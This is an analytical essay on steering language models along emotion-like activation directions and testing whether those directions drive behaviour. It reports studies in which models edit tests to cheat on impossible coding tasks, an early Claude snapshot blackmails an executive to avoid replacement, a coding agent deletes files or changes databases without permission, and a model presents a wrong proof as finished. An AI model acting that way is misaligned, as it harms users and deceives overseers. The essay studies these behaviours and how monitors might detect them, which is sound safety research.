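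A later step in the method appears to remove the emotion itself. For each emotion, the published equations subtract the average shift from every individual shift, to remove details specific to a scenario. But most methods keep that average as the emotion direction. If two angry answers shift the activation by (4, 1) and (4, −1), the average is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are the scenario details without the anger. Steering still raised the average emotional intensity of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from 69.5 to 84.2 out of 100, according to GPT-4o. Perhaps the shifts varied in strength, so that some emotion survived, or perhaps the code differs from the equations. It would be better to omit this step when using the method to build a tone direction.

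EmoVec steers only at the final layer, and this makes it useful as a control. After that layer, the model has only to convert the activation into a score for each possible next token. If W is the table that does the conversion, then, apart from a rescaling step:

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The added term, αWv, doesn't depend on the text. It raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others by the same amounts at every position. Computation at later positions doesn't use the final layer's output, so the term can affect that computation only by changing which words the model generates.

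A researcher could steer towards "desperate" at a middle layer in one set of runs and at the final layer in another, adjusting the strengths until readers found the prose equally desperate. If cheating rose only with middle-layer steering, the wording would be a poor explanation for it. An equal rise in both sets would make it much more plausible that the direction is a marker of style.

The results also show how hard it is to keep content fixed. As the steering grew stronger, similarity between the steered and unsteered answers fell from 0.92 to 0.80 (1 means identical). Some of this drop may reflect the emotional words themselves, since the measure compares whole answers. But in one example, a user describes life as a meaningless routine, and the unsteered reply moves quickly to suggestions, while the steered reply opens with several lines of sympathy. It is partly a matter of definition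 whether this changes only the tone or also what the model is doing for the user. A test of whether the direction marks style should therefore use a choice with a clear answer, such as whether the code cheats.

### When steering breaks the text

Steering can also damage the model's ability to write, which may change its behavior for reasons unrelated to emotion. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell anger from joy in the activations of Llama 3 70B. They used the classifiers' directions to steer the model toward anger or joy at three of its 80 layers. The prompt was only "Write one sentence." Three people who didn't know which steering had produced which sentence rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10.

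The emotional tone changed as intended. Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.3 for pleasantness, and those steered towards anger averaged 1.1. But the angry sentences were also much less coherent, scoring 2.43 compared with 8.45 for the joyful ones. Roughly half the words in the angry sentences weren't recognisable English, and about 40 per cent of the rest were expletives.

Choi and Weber suggest that pushing the activations towards anger moved them into a region the model had never encountered, or that training the model to behave well had left it poor at expressing negative emotions. They tried passing through neutral on the way to anger, which produced slightly more real words but did not improve the coherence ratings.

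A judge who looked only for an angry tone would count this garbled profanity as a success. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, while equally strong steering towards anger garbled it. The usual control, a random direction matched for strength, may therefore not damage the text as much as the direction being tested. Experiments on cheating should report coherence at every steering strength and discount any change that appears only once the text has started to break down.

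### Composed and agitated cheating

Anthropic's experiment on impossible coding tasks is the best-known evidence that emotion-like directions do more than mark style. Steering away from "calm" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more, and its text was obviously agitated. The text included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", a question in capitals about whether the model was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed and methodical, with no visible emotion.

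The push towards "desperate" must have changed something besides tone that influenced the code. If the directions controlled only tone, the extra cheating would have to come from the tone. Frantic prose might make a shortcut more likely, for instance, because people who write frantically often cut corners. But the composed runs contained no frantic prose.

The contrast shows cheating without agitation, but not agitation without extra cheating. Steering with a tone direction such as t could show the second, if it filled the transcript with capital letters without changing the rate of cheating.

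Anthropic's summary doesn't give the proportion of cheating runs that stayed composed, so "in some cases" is also a weak basis for a general conclusion. Comparing only the composed runs wouldn't solve the problem, because these may be the runs in which steering happened to have the least effect, or in which the shortcut was easiest to find. Wording can also matter without being emotional. Steering might make phrases such as "special case" a little more likely, and those phrases might then lead the model to take a shortcut while its prose stays calm. The composed runs are evidence against emotional tone as the cause, but not against every explanation based on wording.

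They also don't show what changed inside the model. It might have given up on honest solutions sooner, misread the test results, or given less weight to its instructions. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, moderate steering along "task badness" had little effect on whether the model recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes before it edited the tests. When the researchers added task badness, the model also wrote more about frustration and going round in circles, so this experiment separates tone from cheating less clearly than Anthropic's composed examples do.

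Strongly subtracting the "desperate" direction stopped the model from cheating altogether, but it also disrupted the model's recognition of failure. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. In one reply, it took the letter F in a row of results, which marks a failure, as confirmation of a pass. The problem was not visible in the model's tone, which was calm, or in its final code, which was honest. The usual check on ability did not reveal it either, because the model still solved a version of the task that could be solved in all 20 attempts, and on that version it was correct to believe that the test had passed.

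Researchers can look for these hidden changes by counting the honest attempts before the first cheat and by asking the model, after each failure, whether the test passed and whether an honest solution exists.

Researchers can also remove almost all variation in wording by stopping an unsteered run after its third failure and keeping that text fixed. The model then answers A or B to choose between two plainly described next steps, one honest and one a cheat. The researchers steer only at the token where the model chooses, and swap the letters in half the trials so that a preference for one letter cancels out. Every version of the model gets the same text and answers with a single letter, which has no tone. If "desperate" still raises the probability of the cheat more than t or a random direction does, agitated prose can't be the reason. But choosing a letter is much easier than writing a working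 cheat, so the effect would still need to appear in full coding runs.

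## Testing whether the direction drives action

On the driver interpretation, activation along the "desperate" direction helps cause the model's choices. Measuring that activation can't test this by itself. If it rises each time before the model cheats, it may be causing the cheating, or failed tests may be causing both the activation and the cheating. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the activation along that direction and keep everything else the same.

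### What each intervention can show

Steering can show that a direction is able to change a model's choices, but not that it caused the choices the model made without steering. A strong intervention may change a choice even if the direction played no part in that choice originally.

Removal tests this second claim. If the "desperate" direction normally contributes to cheating, removing it should make cheating less common. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a test of this kind, although its direction isn't an emotional one. The researchers estimated a direction for a kind of derailed reply from half of their test items, then removed it while the model answered the other half. Derailed replies fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the halves swapped roles. Removing a random direction instead changed the wording of most replies, but 19 and 23 were still derailed.

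The results are easiest to interpret together:

| Adding the direction | Removing it | Random directions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the choice | Changes it the other way | No effect | The model normally uses the direction in making this choice |
| Changes the choice | No effect | No effect | The direction can influence the choice, but the model doesn't normally depend on it |
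| No effect | Changes the choice | No effect | The model needs the direction, but more of it makes no difference |
| Changes the choice | Changes the choice | Similar effects | Any disturbance would do |

Removal sets the reading score to zero, which may be an unusual value. If the score on ordinary text is around 1.5, setting it to zero is itself a push in the opposite direction. A gentler method sets the score to an ordinary value, c:

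h + (c − h · v)v

The earlier example had h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), with a score of 2. Setting c to 1.5 gives (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 0.6), which scores 1.5.

*Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that the standard way of removing a direction at a model's last layer can have too little effect or make the output collapse. It also tests happiness, sadness, anger and fear, measuring how often removing one emotion changes the next word in stories about the other three. This check is useful because if removing anger disturbs the stories about all four emotions, we learn little about anger in particular.

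Steering a model along random directions shows whether any push of the same size would have a similar effect. A researcher needs many random directions because their effects vary widely. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a "pain" direction from sentences about injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to stop replying that an AI can't feel pain, then steered the models and had them choose between pairs of buttons. Five of the buttons were described as relieving the model's pain but having a drawback, such as deleting the user's files. The 32-billion-parameter model chose these buttons 44 per cent of the time when steered toward pain and 22 per cent of the time with the median random direction. But 22 of the 100 random directions had at least as large an effect as the pain direction.

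The pain direction stood out more clearly when the buttons were not described as bringing relief. Given a choice between deleting the user's photos and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photos in 83 per cent of trials with the pain direction, compared with 10 per cent with a sadness direction, 8 per cent with random directions and 7 per cent with a fear direction. But when the alternative was a switch that did nothing, sadness also had a large effect (59 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for pain). Whether an effect seems specific to one emotion can therefore depend on the alternative offered.

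### Preferences and blackmail in Claude

Anthropic tested whether emotion directions influence preferences, using 64 activities that ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities and recorded which it preferred. The model tended to prefer activities that activated positive emotion directions. Steering it toward a positive emotion while it read an option made it prefer that option more.

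We would expect this if the directions carry an evaluation that influences choices. But the model only stated a preference and didn't have to do the activity. The steering might also have made any answer that names the option more likely, whatever the question. We could test this by asking which activity the model would rather avoid.

In the blackmail experiment, the model can take an action that has consequences within the scenario. The executive responsible for replacing the model is having an affair, which gives the model leverage. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The reported rate rose to 72 per cent with steering toward "desperate" and fell to 0 with steering toward "calm".

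Anthropic presents these as separate experiments, so they don't show that calm can cancel out desperation. They also may not be independent evidence, because if the two directions are partly opposed, adding "calm" automatically lowers the "desperate" score. With a cosine similarity of −0.5, for example, adding 10 units of "calm" would lower the "desperate" score by 5.

Results for other emotions make it harder to explain this as a general effect of negativity. Reducing "nervous", an unpleasant emotion, made blackmail more common. If unpleasantness alone drove the blackmail, reducing "nervous" should have made it less common. Anthropic suggests that the reduction took away the model's hesitation.

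Moderate steering along the "angry" direction increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail would have recorded the strong steering as an improvement. Experiments therefore need to record what the model does instead, as well as how often it shows the behavior being tested.

The large increase in the blackmail rate, from 22 to 72 per cent, is good evidence that the "desperate" direction can influence a serious choice, but weaker evidence about why the unsteered snapshot blackmailed anyone. Testing this would require removing "desperate" and measuring how far the rate fell below 22 per cent. Anthropic's summary doesn't report such a test, or a comparison with random directions in this scenario. The rates also don't apply to the released version of the model, which rarely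 resorts to blackmail.

### How strong the push should be

Researchers usually set the strength of the push as a fraction of the activation's length, because lengths differ between models and layers. They then try several strengths. If the direction affects the choice, a stronger push should generally have a larger effect, at least until the model's output starts to degrade.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found this pattern when they steered Qwen3.6-27B with their "task badness" direction. On one impossible coding task, the model cheated 97 per cent of the time without steering. Subtracting the direction at strengths of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 reduced cheating to 83, 39, 10 and 0 per cent. On a second task, adding the direction at strengths of 0.125 and 0.25 raised cheating from 41 per cent to 75 and 87 per cent.

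They compared several directions on the first task, each subtracted at a strength of 0.25:

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | About 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task, but making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting the desperation direction cut cheating by 33 percentage points, but subtracting the nostalgia direction, which has no obvious connection with coding, also cut it by 14. An unrelated emotion is therefore a stricter control than a random direction, and part of the apparent effect of desperation may be common to many emotions. Adding the desperation direction raised cheating on the second task to 83 per cent, almost as much as adding the task badness direction did.

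The strongest pushes also damaged the model. At a strength of −0.25, its scores on standard tests stayed within two points of normal. At −0.5, the strength at which it misread failed tests as passed, it scored 5.8 points lower on school mathematics problems.

Even moderate steering moved the task badness score far outside its normal range. In unsteered runs that ended in cheating, the score rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the activation's length over the ten turns before the cheat. Steering at 0.25 moved it by 25 percentage points, about ten times as much. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes in this direction probably explain only part of the cheating.

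Subtracting points along the direction differs from removing it. Subtracting 25 points from a score of 6 leaves −19, whereas removal would leave 0. The weakest subtraction, 12.5 points, was about twice the original score, yet it cut cheating only from 97 to 83 per cent. Unless smaller subtractions have larger effects, removing the direction at that layer would have reduced cheating by even less. This doesn't show that the model's behaviour is unaffected by how badly a task is going, because other layers could also carry that information.

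Scores from unsteered runs give some support to the idea that the state matters in ordinary use. In 85 per cent of the cheating runs, task badness was higher just before the cheat than ten to twenty turns earlier. But 73 per cent of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated. A fixed threshold would therefore raise many false alarms, so a monitor should do better by tracking the rise within each run.

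The results were less consistent in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness at a strength of 0.10 cut the use of a forbidden shortcut from 18.7 to 4.0 per cent, but adding it had no clear effect. In Gemma-4-31B, steering could increase or decrease cheating on impossible coding tasks. On a business task whose instructions didn't make clear whether opening a competitor's work was allowed, neither task badness nor desperation made any difference.

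Tagliabue and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between steering and natural activation. They used 140 conversations in which a user insulted, manipulated or dismissed the model. Such conversations raise the pain score without steering, yet the model never chose to delete the user's photos in 560 first choices. Deleting the photos is an extreme act, so there may still be milder effects, but a high rate of deletion under steering is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

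Their effect also appeared only within a narrow range of strengths. At half the usual strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the usual strength, the choice depended on the button's position. At the chosen strengths, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 99.6 per cent of simple questions with two possible answers correctly, but the 72-billion-parameter model fell from 100 to 76.5 per cent. Some of the larger model's harmful choices may therefore have been simple mistakes.

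### Checking that a choice is a preference

If a steered model keeps choosing a harmful button, it may prefer what the button does, or steering may just make the button's name a more likely answer. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this by asking the steered 32-billion-parameter model which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. On 52 per cent of prompts, it named the harmful button both times. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse, so the researchers don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

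*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) used a similar reversal, and there the effect did behave like a preference. Its main experiment also rules out wording as an explanation, because the model's input text is the same with and without steering.

The researchers started with short first-person passages written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 56 passages for each of four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread), plus 96 neutral passages. For each of seven open models, they averaged the middle-layer activations separately for the positive and negative passages, then subtracted the negative average from the positive one. They then removed the ten directions along which activations on the neutral passages varied most. This gave each model a direction for valence rather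 than for any single emotion.

In the experiment, the model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visits each zone six times and writes a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers steer the model only during its visits to one zone. They then switch the steering off and ask which zone it wants to continue in. They measure its preference as a margin:

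margin = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

Here p is the model's probability of naming a zone. A margin of zero means no preference, and a positive margin means a preference for the steered zone.

Positive steering made the model write about birdsong and forest paths, and negative steering made it write about menacing shadows. The model then tended to choose the more pleasant zone. It could have been responding to its own descriptions, which did affect its choice when it reread them without steering.

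To separate the two effects, Berg and Kaiser used the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read and which the model uses when it processes later tokens. They had the model write all its descriptions without steering. Then they had it reread the conversation while they steered it only on the passages about one zone, and they turned the steering off before it chose. The text was therefore identical at every steering strength, and only the cached results differed.

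In OLMo-2-32B, the study's main model, the margin still rose steadily as the steering became more positive. In one session, full positive steering raised it from 1.78 to 3.53, which increased the probability of choosing the steered zone over the other from about 86 to 97 per cent. The model named the same zone in both cases, so a clear change in the margin doesn't always change the choice.

Asking which zone the model would rather avoid reversed the effect in every model that had shown it. Steering therefore wasn't simply making one zone's name more likely. The researchers combined the answers to both questions and compared the effect of valence with that of 24 random directions of the same size. Valence had a larger effect than the strongest random direction in all seven models, but the combined measure hides some important differences:

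| Model | Full strength, as a share of typical activation length | Effect of hidden steering on choice |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.30 | Clear |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.30 | Clear |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | Clear |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | Clear |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.70 | Clear, but strong steering impaired recall of the text |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.30 | Only when asked which zone to avoid |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.15 | Not robust, and smaller again at the strongest doses |

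A random direction may not represent anything in the model, so Berg and Kaiser also tried directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a clear effect, these changed the model's choice less than the valence direction did. In most models, steering had little effect on how accurately the model could repeat the passages, so it probably hadn't changed the model's memory of each zone.

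Full strength for each model was the strongest steering that left its text mostly coherent, so the main results still involve large changes to the activations. But in the three models where the researchers tried much weaker steering, the effect remained detectable at one thirty-second of full strength. For OLMo-2-32B, that is less than 1 per cent of the typical activation length, so the effect is less likely to be a product of unnatural activations.

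### Whose preference it is

The hidden steering seems to attach a value to the zone. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits to be about a person called Maya, steering her visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits had. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. If the model were representing how it had felt during a visit, steering its own visits should have had a larger effect on its choice, and its predictions about Sam shouldn't have changed.

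This result fits a combination of the appraisal and driver readings, because the model appears to store something like an evaluation of the zone and then use it to choose. But the researchers supplied that evaluation themselves. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary successes and failures leave similar traces, or that a specific direction such as "desperate" would have this effect.

The link between valence and choice also depends on training. In OLMo-2-32B, it was nearly absent in the base model, which was trained only to predict text, and still weak after training on example conversations. Most of it appeared during preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies. The valence direction itself hardly changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between stages. A model can therefore have a well-formed valence direction that has little effect on its choices.

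In a final experiment, the researchers gave OLMo-2-32B tools to apply or clear the steering, which they described only as an "adjustment". The model cleared strong negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with about 7 per cent for random directions and 4 to 5 per cent for positive steering. It rarely applied positive steering to itself. The steering was active when the model decided and had also affected its earlier text, so although this looks like avoidance of a negative state, negative steering might simply make words such as "reset" more likely. The researchers ran this test on only one model, and all the other choices in the study were between meaningless zones.

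### Refusing requests and agreeing with users

Arousal also affects how often a model refuses harmful requests. Sun and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B as part of their study of valence and arousal. Without steering, the model refused 86.5 per cent of the requests. Lowering arousal at a strength of 0.30 raised this to 93.5 per cent, and raising arousal by the same amount cut it to 59.5 per cent. Steering along nine random directions had almost no effect.

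The largest changes in refusal rate are the least trustworthy because they came with many abnormal outputs. At a strength of 0.45, raising arousal cut refusals to 5 per cent, but between 29 and 71 per cent of outputs under arousal steering at that strength were abnormal. At a strength of 0.10, where output was almost always normal and accuracy on mathematics problems stayed within one point, the refusal rate ranged only from 82.5 to 90 per cent. Results were cleaner in a second model, Qwen3-14B, where the refusal rate ranged from 67 to 95.5 per cent with less than 1 per cent abnormal output, though this took steering about seven times as strong.

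Higher arousal also made Llama more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. On multiple-choice questions about politics, agreement rose from 78 to 84 per cent with higher arousal and fell to 61 per cent with lower arousal. The changes were smaller on questions about philosophy, where agreement ranged from 65 to 71 per cent.

The lexical mediation that Sun and colleagues propose may not explain all of this. When they froze the scores of 21 words such as "can't" and "Here" at their values from the first step of the reply, mild steering toward low arousal still raised refusals from 26 to 44 per cent. The frozen scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word, so this result allows for another route but doesn't prove there is one. Refusal words are also a poor explanation for changes on multiple-choice questions, where the model isn't deciding whether to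 refuse.

In other tasks, steering has had little measurable effect. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, steered a small security model built by their company, Alias Robotics. Over ten runs each, steering with the "calm", "desperate" and "serene" directions raised the model's success rate on a set of exercises by about 2 percentage points, but all three 95 per cent intervals included zero. A placebo direction, "docile", lowered the rate by 0.7 points, which is also consistent with no effect. Five kinds of emotion steering changed none of the 79 decisions made by a separate component of the model that sorts requests into categories.

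One policy outperformed the unsteered model by 4.2 points (interval 2.2 to 6.1). It switched between the three directions according to the task, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them. The researchers tested many other configurations and didn't adjust the interval for the number of comparisons, so a chance result is more likely than the interval implies.

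## Testing whether "emotion" is the right description

Steering with an emotion direction can change what a model does, but this doesn't show that "emotion" is a good name for what it represents. Researchers chose the emotion words before they looked inside the model, and stories about desperate people will always yield a direction they can label "desperate". Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, suggests that the model may represent features of situations, and that emotion directions respond to these features because people describe those situations in emotional words.

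The features Peiris has in mind include how tight the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many actions remain open, and whether the consequences can be undone. On this hypothesis, the model continues each kind of situation the way its training text usually does. An agent under pressure with few options left takes extreme measures; one with a clear path and the right tools presses ahead, sometimes past a boundary; and one that has broken a rule while being watched hides it. People would readily call the first agent desperate, but no emotion word fits the last one nearly as well. If Peiris is right, a monitor built on emotion directions could miss the concealment.

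### What a projection can miss

Peiris describes the emotion scores as a projection, which keeps the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. Suppose an activation has three numbers, standing for "few options left", "can't be undone" and "someone is watching", and the "desperate" direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Situation | Activation | "Desperate" score |
|---|---|---|
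| Stuck on a task | (5, 0, 0) | 4.0 |
| About to delete the only copy of a file | (0, 5, 0) | 3.0 |
| Hiding a mistake from a supervisor | (0, 0, 5) | 0 |

The model represents all three situations equally strongly, but the score for hiding a mistake is zero. The other two situations get similar scores for different reasons.

Using many emotion directions reduces the chance of missing something but doesn't eliminate it. In Gemma 2 27B, for example, 171 directions can cover at most 171 of the 4,608 dimensions, leaving at least 4,437 that the emotion scores can't measure. This count doesn't show whether those remaining dimensions contain anything relevant to misbehaviour.

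Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that details of the story settings might have affected their directions. Peiris thinks the problem is more general, because any method that starts from emotion words will recover whatever correlates with those words. She is right that extraction can't show whether "emotion" is the right description, but it can't confirm her own hypothesis either. A researcher who started from stories about narrowing options would get a "narrowing options" direction that also picked up desperation.

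### Destructive actions

Most of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's researchers collected real sessions in which the model, working as a coding agent, had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue it under different kinds of steering.

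They used directions for personality traits as well as emotions. They estimated the trait directions by prompting models to act with different personalities and comparing the activations.

| Direction added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
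| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The scores in unsteered sessions fit the same pattern. On average, scores for pleasant emotions were higher, and scores for unpleasant emotions and careful traits were lower, just before a destructive action than at moments in similar sessions when the model stopped to think. But the two groups differed in whether the model paused as well as in whether it did damage. A third group, in which the model acted at once but harmlessly, would help show whether the scores are related to pausing or to doing damage.

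Anthropic suggests that unpleasant emotion directions might make the model stop and think, much as people tend to ruminate and feel less in control when their mood is bad. Peiris objects that paranoia is an emotional state while perfectionism is a personality trait, so it would be odd for them to have the same effect. She thinks both put the model into the kind of situation that calls for care.

That is possible, but different causes often have the same effect. A nervous traveller and a meticulous one will both check their passport twice. A better test would remove the "cautious" direction from the "paranoid" one, as the earlier test did with tone, and steer with the remainder. If the remainder still makes the model deliberate, the "paranoid" direction contributes something besides caution.

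The effect may come from arousal rather than pleasantness. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are both pleasant and low in arousal, while frustration and paranoia are both unpleasant and agitated. Steering with "ecstatic", which is pleasant but high in arousal, and "gloomy", which is unpleasant but low in arousal, would help to show which one matters.

Peiris also sees a conflict between these results and those on cheating. Unpleasant emotions seem to protect against destructive actions, but desperation precedes cheating, and steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward "calm" made it cheat less often. The results are consistent if different emotions have different effects, or if the same emotion helps in some tasks and hurts in others. Fear, for example, can keep a climber away from an edge but make a student do worse on an exam. Calm could plausibly make a coding agent less likely to pause before destroying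 files, but more likely to give up on an impossible task instead of cheating.

She replies that this flexibility makes the emotional account hard to refute. This is a fair objection if researchers decide what each emotion does after seeing the results. But the situational account is just as flexible, because "the model completes the pattern appropriate to its situation" fits almost any behaviour until someone says in advance which situations lead to which actions. Supporters of both accounts would need to write down how they expect each direction to affect each behaviour before running the experiment.

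### Desperation and a wrong proof

In Claude Mythos Preview, as in Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" score tended to rise while the model was failing. In one episode, the model was asked to prove an unprovable inequality. The score climbed during its genuine attempts and stayed high as the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck". It fell when the model settled for a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked this approach 56 times, and the score jumped again when the model briefly expressed doubt that the approach would succeed. Toward the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

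Peiris thinks the satisfaction doesn't fit the emotional account, because the model had achieved nothing. In her view, the scores tracked the model's situation as it went from having no path forward, to having one, to presenting finished work.

Emotions depend on what someone believes, and a student who hands in a wrong proof may be very satisfied with it. Appraisal theory predicts satisfaction when a goal appears to have been met, so high "satisfied" activation on a wrong proof would be puzzling only if the model also represented the proof as wrong. To check, researchers could train a probe to distinguish proofs the model accepts from proofs it rejects, then apply it to the final answer. If the probe indicated rejection while "satisfied" stayed high, the direction might be tracking the confident tone of a conclusion or the task being nearly over.

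In another episode, the model had to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output, and it tried 847 times. "Frustrated" peaked early, during the first dozen or so failures, while "desperate" built up gradually. Both accounts can explain this, since the model was blocked at first but had plenty of other things to try, and later it had fewer. However, the model also wrote comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate", so part of the rise in "desperate" may reflect the text it was producing.

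Peiris is less convincing on steering. She argues that if desperation caused cheating, increasing it should make the model behave in a visibly desperate way, yet Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated in a composed way. This is a fair challenge to a theory such as Ekman's, in which an emotion changes expression and action together, though even he allows that some people hold an emotion back. But it doesn't undermine the driver reading, which is about the model's choices rather than its tone.

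Later in the same paper, she writes that steering with desperation "changed the output register but not the behavioural outcome". This contradicts her earlier description, in which desperation steering increased cheating without visible desperation. She may have meant that adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" led to similar amounts of cheating in different tones, but both changed the behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't support her warning that steering toward calm might alter only the tone. Anthropic's finding that steering toward calm reduced cheating is evidence against the warning, at least for that task.

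### Preferred tasks

The results on preferences fit her hypothesis better. Anthropic showed four Claude models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and asked them to complete the one they preferred in each pair. The researchers ranked the tasks using Elo ratings, as in chess, and recorded emotion scores just before each model responded to a task.

The ratings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with valence, between −0.14 and +0.22, although a clear correlation would be expected if the models preferred tasks that put them in a pleasant state. The correlations with arousal were higher, between +0.35 and +0.43 in all four models. In Mythos Preview, the emotions most closely associated with preferred tasks were "awestruck", "amazed" and "infatuated", and the one most closely associated with disliked tasks was "indifferent", at −0.61. But the top three for preferred tasks included "alarmed"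 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and "enraged" in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concludes that the scores reflect heightened engagement and not necessarily positive feeling.

Some of these scores may come from the user's circumstances. Mythos Preview's favourite tasks included helping the worried owner of an old dog with abnormal blood tests and helping a small business owner who had missed a loan deadline while in hospital. When the researchers asked the model which task was most helpful instead of which it preferred, the emotion most strongly associated with its choices was "desperate", at +0.48. The simplest explanation is that help matters most to people who are in trouble. We can't tell from this whether the direction represents the trouble or the user's emotion, but the result gives little reason to think that the model was desperate.

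Anthropic also found a sparse feature that is active on intellectual tasks with many parts. Among the emotion directions, it was closest to "stimulated" and "inspired". Its activity correlated with the task ratings at 0.47, nearly as strongly as "awestruck" did. The feature could naturally be named "interest" or "complex, open-ended task". To choose between the names, researchers could write complex tasks that most people would find tedious, such as reconciling twelve inconsistent expense reports, and simple tasks that most would find fascinating. A feature for interest should respond more to the fascinating tasks.

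### An overlap of 0.13

Anthropic compared another sparse feature, for unsafe and risky code, with all the emotion directions. The ten closest were all for unpleasant, high-arousal emotions. "Hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" were the closest, each with a cosine similarity of about 0.13.

This overlap is small. Squaring it gives 0.017, so each of these directions accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length. The overlap is still larger than we would expect from chance, because two random directions in a 4,608-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.015. Directions in real models are less evenly spread, so chance overlaps can be larger, but it would be surprising if the ten closest emotions were all of the same kind by chance.

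It is tempting to conclude that 98 per cent of the feature lies outside the emotion directions, but that doesn't follow. Consider a feature f and two emotion directions, a and b:

f = (1, 0)

a = (0.13, 0.99)

b = (−0.13, 0.99)

The cosine similarity of f is only 0.13 with emotion direction a and −0.13 with b. Yet a − b = (0.26, 0), which points exactly along f. The feature would therefore be barely noticeable in either emotion score alone, but could be recovered completely from the difference between them.

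This matters because Peiris proposes computing the same cosine similarities for features related to concealment. Those would show which emotion directions are closest to each feature, but not whether the feature lies outside the space spanned by all of them. To test that, researchers would need to find the combination of emotion directions that best reproduces each feature and calculate how much of the feature's squared length it captures, as Khan and colleagues did for sentiment. They would also need to compare the result with that for a random direction, which would have about 3.7 per cent of its squared length inside the emotion space if there were 171 independent emotion directions in a 4,608-dimensional space.

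Steering with the risky-code feature had unexpected effects in a session where the model had searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Anthropic found that strengthening the feature often stopped the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also stopped the search, because the model used ordinary methods and never considered the risky one. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and a negative judgement of it, with the judgement determining the model's behaviour when the feature is strong enough. If so, the feature describes a situation and also contains something like an evaluation.

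### How an appraisal differs from a situational feature

The two hypotheses differ in whether they involve evaluation. "Few options left" describes a situation regardless of who is in it, while an appraisal also depends on what someone wants. For example, a chess position that leaves one player with only one legal move is usually bad for that player and good for the opponent.

A researcher can use this to test the "desperate" direction by keeping the situation the same and changing the goal. Suppose that the model is reading a log from a server whose disk is nearly full. In some runs its task is to keep the server working, and in others its task is to fill the disk on purpose, to check that an alarm goes off. A second log shows space being freed on the disk. Here is one possible set of "desperate" scores:

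| | Task: keep the server working | Task: fill the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Disk filling up | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Disk emptying | 0.4 | 1.2 |

As in the dosage test, the quantity to look at is a difference between two differences:

(1.8 − 0.4) − (0.6 − 1.2) = 2.0

If the direction only tracked a shortage of disk space, filling the disk would raise the score by the same amount under both tasks, and the result would be zero. The result would also be zero if the score only rose with certain words in the log or the instructions, because their effects would cancel. A large positive result means that the direction responds to whether events are going badly for the goal.

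If a user is trying to save the server and the model is only summarising the log, the score might follow the user's interests rather than the model's. To find out, researchers would need to vary the user's goal separately from the assistant's, as in the earlier test with a panicking user and a successful assistant.

Peiris could reply that a threatened goal is a feature of the situation. Her list includes the persistence of a goal, and an agent can hardly run out of options unless it is trying to do something. If her "situational contexts" include whether events are good or bad for someone's goal, her hypothesis is very close to appraisal theory, in which Lazarus defined each emotion by what a situation means to the person in it. The remaining disagreement would be about whether to call the result an emotion, which experiments on activations alone could not settle.

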